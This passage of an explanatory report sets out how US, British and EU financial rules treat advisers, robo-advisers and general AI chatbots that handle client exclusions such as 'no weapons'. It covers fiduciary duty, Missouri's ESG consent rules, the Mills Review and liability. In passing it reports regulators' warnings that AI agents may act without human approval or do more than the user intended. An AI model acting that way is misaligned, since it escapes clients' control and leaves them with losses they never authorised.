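An investment adviser gives advice for a fee and often manages the account. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary and must put the client's interests ahead of its own. In 2019 the SEC explained that this fiduciary duty includes a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means learning enough about the client to give advice in their best interest, and monitoring the account as the relationship requires. Loyalty means removing conflicts of interest, or disclosing them clearly enough for the client to give informed consent.

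A broker mainly carries out trades. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. This duty usually ends with the recommendation. If a broker recommends an aircraft-parts maker and that company buys a missile maker a year later, the broker generally doesn't have to notice, but an adviser who manages the account under a weapons ban does.

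Advisers have to ask about a client's finances, investing experience and goals, but they don't have to ask about weapons or religion. What a client says about those subjects can still bind the firm. Regulation Best Interest lists facts that a broker must consider, such as age, tax status and risk tolerance, and ends with "any other information the retail customer may disclose". An adviser has to serve the client's objectives, and "no weapons" is an objective. If the adviser agrees to exclude weapons, that will normally become part of the contract too. A firm that advertises an exclusion but doesn't apply it also risks a penalty for misleading clients, like the one Inspire received.

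The SEC checks whether advisers and funds apply the exclusions they promise. In 2021 its examiners warned that some advisers didn't properly track clients' exclusions, so barred shares could end up in the clients' accounts. In October 2024 the fund manager WisdomTree paid $4 million to settle charges that funds it had promised to keep free of fossil fuels and tobacco had invested in companies involved in both.

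An adviser can turn down an instruction that it can't carry out, provided it tells the client. However, many robo-advisers have a reason to accept reasonable ones. A firm that runs thousands of accounts in the same way could look like an unregistered fund. SEC Rule 3a-4 protects it from being treated as one if, among other conditions, it lets clients impose reasonable restrictions, such as types of shares it must not buy, and asks at least once a year whether they want to add or change any. This is the closest American rules come to requiring firms to ask about ethics, but the rule is optional and doesn't mention ethics. A firm could also argue that "nothing that wrecks the climate" is too vague to be a reasonable restriction.

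### The SEC's advice on questionnaires

In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers. Its main subjects are disclosure, suitability and compliance (Morgan Lewis, *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers*, 2017). The SEC (2017) described the guidance as suggestions, but the underlying duties are binding.

The guidance suggests that a firm explain what its algorithm does and assumes, how it uses the client's answers and how far people are involved. A firm shouldn't imply that its advice covers more than it does. If the program considers only age, income and risk tolerance, the client should know that it won't take account of their views on weapons.

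The staff also advise firms to consider whether their questions gather enough information, whether clients can understand them, and what happens when answers conflict. A form with a single box for "sustainable investing" would gather too little information about the invented client. If the client asked for no big losses and then chose the most aggressive portfolio, the software could show a warning or send the file to a person.

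Under the guidance, firms should test their code before and after they start using it, supervise any outside developer and tell clients about changes that could significantly affect their portfolios. The guidance predates LLM advisers, and these compliance steps are harder to apply to them because the supplier can replace the model.

### What American regulators say about AI

American regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. FINRA told brokerage firms in June 2024 that its rules apply whatever technology they use, and it holds a firm responsible for its chatbot's messages to customers as it does for an employee's. In December 2025 it added warnings about AI agents, which may act without human approval, do more than the user intended or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. The SEC's examiners made automated advice one of their priorities for the year to September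 2026. They planned to check whether firms describe their tools accurately and whether the tools' recommendations fit clients' profiles.

The SEC once wanted to go further. Its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics would have required firms to remove or neutralise any conflict of interest that led their technology to put the firm's interests ahead of an investor's. Disclosing the conflict wouldn't have been enough. For example, a tool might steer the invented client into the firm's own climate fund, which costs 0.6% a year, when a similar fund costs 0.2%. The client would then pay an extra $800 a year on $200,000.

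Supporters of the proposal could argue that few clients would understand a conflict hidden in a model, even if a document disclosed it. Industry groups called the proposal "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed" in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*. Critics often complained that its definition of technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. They were right, but a narrower rule could have fixed that.

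The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), any future action in this area would need a new proposal. Alston & Bird's *SEC Withdraws Multiple Rule Proposals* (2025) describes the withdrawal as part of a move away from making policy through enforcement. The withdrawal did not change the fiduciary duty or Regulation Best Interest, so an adviser with the expensive climate fund still has to disclose the conflict and give advice in the client's best interest.

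Firms that exaggerate their use of AI still risk penalties. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges over false claims about AI. In April 2025, under new leadership, the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were making by hand.

### Should clients have to sign for their values?

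Some American politicians worry that advisers will pursue ethical goals the client never chose. Missouri responded in June 2023 with two rules for brokers and advisers. The state would treat it as dishonest or unethical for them to give advice that included a social or other "nonfinancial" objective without first getting the client's signature on a consent form, according to Proskauer's *Missouri Court Enjoins Missouri’s Anti-ESG Rules for Financial Advisers*. The form used the state's wording, in which clients acknowledged that the advice was inconsistent with maximising their financial return. PLANADVISER's *Missouri Court Strikes Anti-ESG Rules* reports that clients would have had to sign again at least every three years. John Ashcroft, Missouri's secretary of state, introduced the rules after the state senate chose not to pass similar bills.

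A reasonable argument for getting consent is that the money belongs to the client, who can't agree to a lower return without knowing about it. Some LLMs seem to underestimate what investors expect ESG investing to cost. Signed consent could also protect clients who want ethics left out. The German savings bank described earlier recommended green funds even to clients who had stated no sustainability preference.

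Missouri's rules counted any objective other than the maximum financial return as nonfinancial, according to SIFMA's *Court Strikes Down Missouri Rules That Violate Federal Law* (2024). SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, had sued the state in August 2023, arguing that the rules could cover tax planning, diversification, risk tolerance and religious faith (SIFMA, 2023). On that reading, the invented client's "I don't want big losses" might need a signature, just as "no weapons" does. The complaint also gave the example of an adviser who thinks a carmaker that builds only petrol engines is a riskier investment than one that also makes electric motors. Missouri might treat that as a social objective, though the adviser is making a financial judgement.

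A federal court largely agreed with SIFMA, whose members would have had to deal with the paperwork, and in August 2024 it barred Missouri from enforcing the rules anywhere in the state. Vedder Price's *District Court Issues Injunction Against Missouri ESG Rules* (2024) reports that the court found the required wording misleading, the rules more extensive than necessary and the definition too vague, especially given the penalties. The court entered final judgment in October 2024 and awarded SIFMA its legal fees, according to SIFMA's *Court Enters Final Judgment in Case Striking Down Missouri Consent Rules* (2024).

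A neutral form would meet most of the supporters' concerns. It could record the client's request and its likely cost without stating that the choice conflicts with good investing. It should work the same way for a pacifist, a Muslim and a conservative who wants to avoid companies that campaign.

The SEC has also dropped a proposal to make advisers disclose more about how they use ESG factors (Seward & Kissel, 2025). Many states restrict ESG investing with public money, such as state pension funds, but those laws don't govern a private client's account. Workplace retirement plans have separate federal rules. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting its investment manager's ESG interests influence their plan. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees hadn't proved a loss. An adviser who follows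 one client's written request is in a very different position, because the values are the client's own.

### Suitability and the Consumer Duty in Britain

British firms that give personal advice or manage portfolios must assess suitability much as EU firms do, because Britain's rules grew out of the EU's. Britain left the EU before it added questions about sustainability preferences, and hasn't adopted them since. A British adviser therefore doesn't have to ask about ethics, but if a client says "no weapons", that is an objective the advice should fit. Since May 2024, the FCA has also required firms' sustainability claims to be fair, clear and not misleading.

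Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty applies even when a firm gives no personal advice. If a firm's "no weapons" filter removes only makers of landmines and cluster bombs, but its tests show that most users think the filter removes all defence companies, the firm should rewrite the description or change the filter, not just add a small footnote.

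Only about 9% of British adults take traditional financial advice each year. Since April 2026, authorised firms in Britain have also been able to offer targeted support, a service between general information and full advice. They can make suggestions designed for groups of people with similar circumstances, such as a diversified fund for people in their forties who hold a lot of cash. A firm could perhaps define a group who want to avoid arms makers, but it couldn't design a portfolio around the invented client's exact thresholds. The client would need regulated advice or portfolio management for that.

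A general chatbot can respond to those thresholds in seconds. Regulated firms complain that it can offer more personal help than targeted support allows, without having to follow the same rules.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, concludes that Britain's existing framework is broadly sound, and it doesn't call for separate AI rules. But it expects the framework to come under pressure as AI moves from helping people to acting for them.

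The review describes five roles for the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts alongside it, and a consultant makes the decision after AI compares options and recommends one. An approver authorises actions AI has prepared, and an observer lets it act within agreed limits and watches the results. The invented client still makes the decision when asking for a list of shares and buying them personally. But if an agent reclassifies companies and trades every week, the client is only an observer and may not learn about a misreading until the account already holds shares in the arms maker.

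Mills thinks the Consumer Duty is fairly easy to apply while AI supports human decisions. When the AI acts more autonomously, the client's consent at the start may not be enough, because the AI could go on to make thousands of small choices. This concern applies to ethical choices as well as financial ones. For example, a client who approved a 5% limit on weapons revenue in January hasn't necessarily agreed to how the agent treats a new kind of military software in June.

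The review also commissioned a survey of 5,026 British adults. About 26% trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. One in five said they would probably or definitely use AI that acted on its own within preset goals, but this may not predict how many would actually hand over their savings.

In Britain, individual managers can be personally accountable for failures in their area, so blaming an AI model is a poor defence. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) highlights the review's warning that a human check works only if the reviewer has the right information and can question the AI's output. It also notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee wants the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI.

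### The argument over general chatbots

In Britain, a company that gives regulated advice by way of business needs the FCA's authorisation, whatever technology it uses. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA believes that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it.

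In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's conclusion about users of general-purpose AI. His objection has some force, because a human who took the client's age, savings and values and replied with ten shares to buy would seem very much to be making a personal recommendation. But a chatbot company mostly sells general software and may not be in the business of giving investment advice. Requiring authorisation could also lead companies to block questions about money, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser. The case for regulation would be stronger if the company earned commission on the investments its chatbot recommended.

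Pressure on the FCA has grown during 2026. In January, the Treasury Committee warned that unregulated financial advice from AI search engines could mislead consumers (Freshfields, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA over regulating ChatGPT (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026). In October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

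Instead, the FCA has asked AI companies for clearer disclaimers, but gave no deadline. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, made the request in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes her warning that the technology can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

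Users do seem to need the information. EconoTimes reports that 44% of younger respondents in the FCA's July survey wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated (Grice gives 40%). In the larger survey for the Mills Review, only 40% of people knew that they would have no formal recourse if a general AI tool advised them on investments. But the invented client can't learn from a disclaimer whether a particular company makes missiles. The disclaimer may also help the chatbot company defend itself in court.

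Mills recommended that the FCA review general chatbots within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The review could lead to new guidance, a request for the government to change the regulatory boundary, or no change. The FCA is working on six of the seven recommendations. In November it also set out what it expects of firms that use AI agents, including transparent communication with customers, according to *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

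### Three requests to three kinds of tool

The invented client could put much the same wishes to three kinds of tool, and the law would treat the answers differently.

| Request | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a general chatbot: "I'm 45, with $200,000 to invest for 20 years. No weapons, nothing that wrecks the climate, and no big losses. Which shares should I buy?" | Unsettled | Not regulated advice, in the FCA's view | Looks like a personal recommendation, but the provider may not count as an investment firm |
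| To an index builder: "Large companies with no weapons and nothing that wrecks the climate" | Depends on whether the tool only filters, or the firm recommends or manages investments | Probably not advice if it only filters; may be portfolio management if the firm chooses and trades | Much the same as in Britain |
| To a human adviser, who types into an internal tool: "Draft a portfolio for this client: no weapons, nothing that wrecks the climate, no big losses" | The adviser's advice | The adviser's advice | The adviser's advice |

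American law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a genuine newsletter that gave every reader the same impersonal advice wasn't an adviser. A general chatbot's reply to this client is personal, and a paid subscription might count as compensation. But the chatbot's company could argue that it sells general software and isn't in the advice business.

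Winning that argument might not help the client much. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel a contract and recover what they paid under it, but not to claim investment losses. On a $20 monthly subscription, that is at most $240 a year. The client could sue for negligence under state law, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people who weren't owed a professional duty. The provider's terms may also limit its liability.

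A disclaimer can strengthen a chatbot provider's defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented accusations against him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, giving weight to the company's warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong. An investor's claim would raise different legal questions, but the provider would probably point to similar warnings.

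In Britain, the client couldn't normally take a chatbot company to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Mills notes that consumer protection law may sometimes provide redress, but how well it works depends on the circumstances. If a court accepted Fatchett's view, the company could face criminal charges, because giving regulated advice without authorisation can be a crime.

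In the EU, a firm gives investment advice when it recommends particular investments to someone and either presents them as suitable for that person or bases the recommendation on their circumstances. ESMA warned investors in March 2025 that publicly available AI tools may be inaccurate and that their providers aren't authorised to give investment advice. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will treat software as a product, but they cover injuries and damage to property or data, not investment losses.

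The position is more complicated if the chatbot can trade. Mills reports that the American platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own AI agents to their accounts. If such an agent misreads "no weapons" and buys an arms maker, the broker has carried out an order from the customer's agent. The customer may have nobody to blame except the company that supplied the model. Freshfields expects that firms will ask a person to confirm each step if they can't settle who would pay for such mistakes.

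**The index builder.** A tool that only filters shares by criteria the client picks is usually not giving advice. In examples published for brokers in 2001, FINRA's predecessor said that a search engine customers used to sort shares by industry or performance normally made no recommendation. But if customers entered their age, finances and risk tolerance, and the tool returned specific securities to meet their goal, the broker had made a recommendation. The request to the index builder leaves out those personal details, but an AI agent that decides what "wrecks the climate" means does more than sort a list.

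Public's Generated Assets is easier to classify because a registered investment adviser runs it, so the fiduciary duty applies. The clause in its brochure about supplying context can't remove that duty, because American law voids any agreement to waive it. The adviser can limit what the service covers, and it could point out that the client saw the list before investing. That defence would be reasonable if the list included an obvious arms maker, but weaker if the weapons revenue came from an obscure subsidiary.

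In Britain and the EU, a firm's duties can depend on how its tool trades as well as on what it recommends. A firm that uses its own judgement to choose and replace shares under a client's mandate is managing a portfolio and has to assess suitability. It doesn't have to do so if the client picks every share and the firm only executes the orders, though a British firm would still have to follow the Consumer Duty.

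Responsibility is clearest when the AI is the adviser's internal tool and the client never deals with it. The adviser's firm answers for the recommendation in all three places. The firm can seek compensation from its software supplier if their contract allows it, but the client doesn't have to wait for that.

A firm is unlikely to escape responsibility for what its AI tells customers by blaming the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot, and ordered it to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but FINRA and the FCA take a similar view of the firms they supervise.

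### What the client could recover

A client of a regulated firm should normally complain to the firm first. In Britain, the client can then go free of charge to the Ombudsman, which can order compensation and payments for distress or inconvenience. The client may also be able to sue over a breach of the suitability rules, though not over the Consumer Duty alone. In the United States, customers can take brokers to arbitration through FINRA. Claims against advisers usually depend on state law and the contract, which may also require arbitration. EU countries set their own rules on compensation.

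Misreading a client's risk tolerance is the easier error to value in money. In the earlier example, the client agreed to a loss limit of $30,000, but a 40% fall in shares would cost them $48,000. The client could claim the extra $18,000, and the written limit would be strong evidence.

A misread ethical preference may cause no financial loss. If the tool puts $4,000 into an arms maker and the shares rise 12%, the client has made $480 from a company they never wanted to own. A court that compensates only for financial losses might award nothing. The client can ask the firm to sell the shares, refund some of its fees and cover any tax on the sale, and in Britain the Ombudsman might also award compensation for distress. It is safer to agree on a remedy beforehand. The contract could require the firm to sell any barred holding within five working days of finding it, pay the trading costs and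 tax, and give the client any profit to keep or donate.
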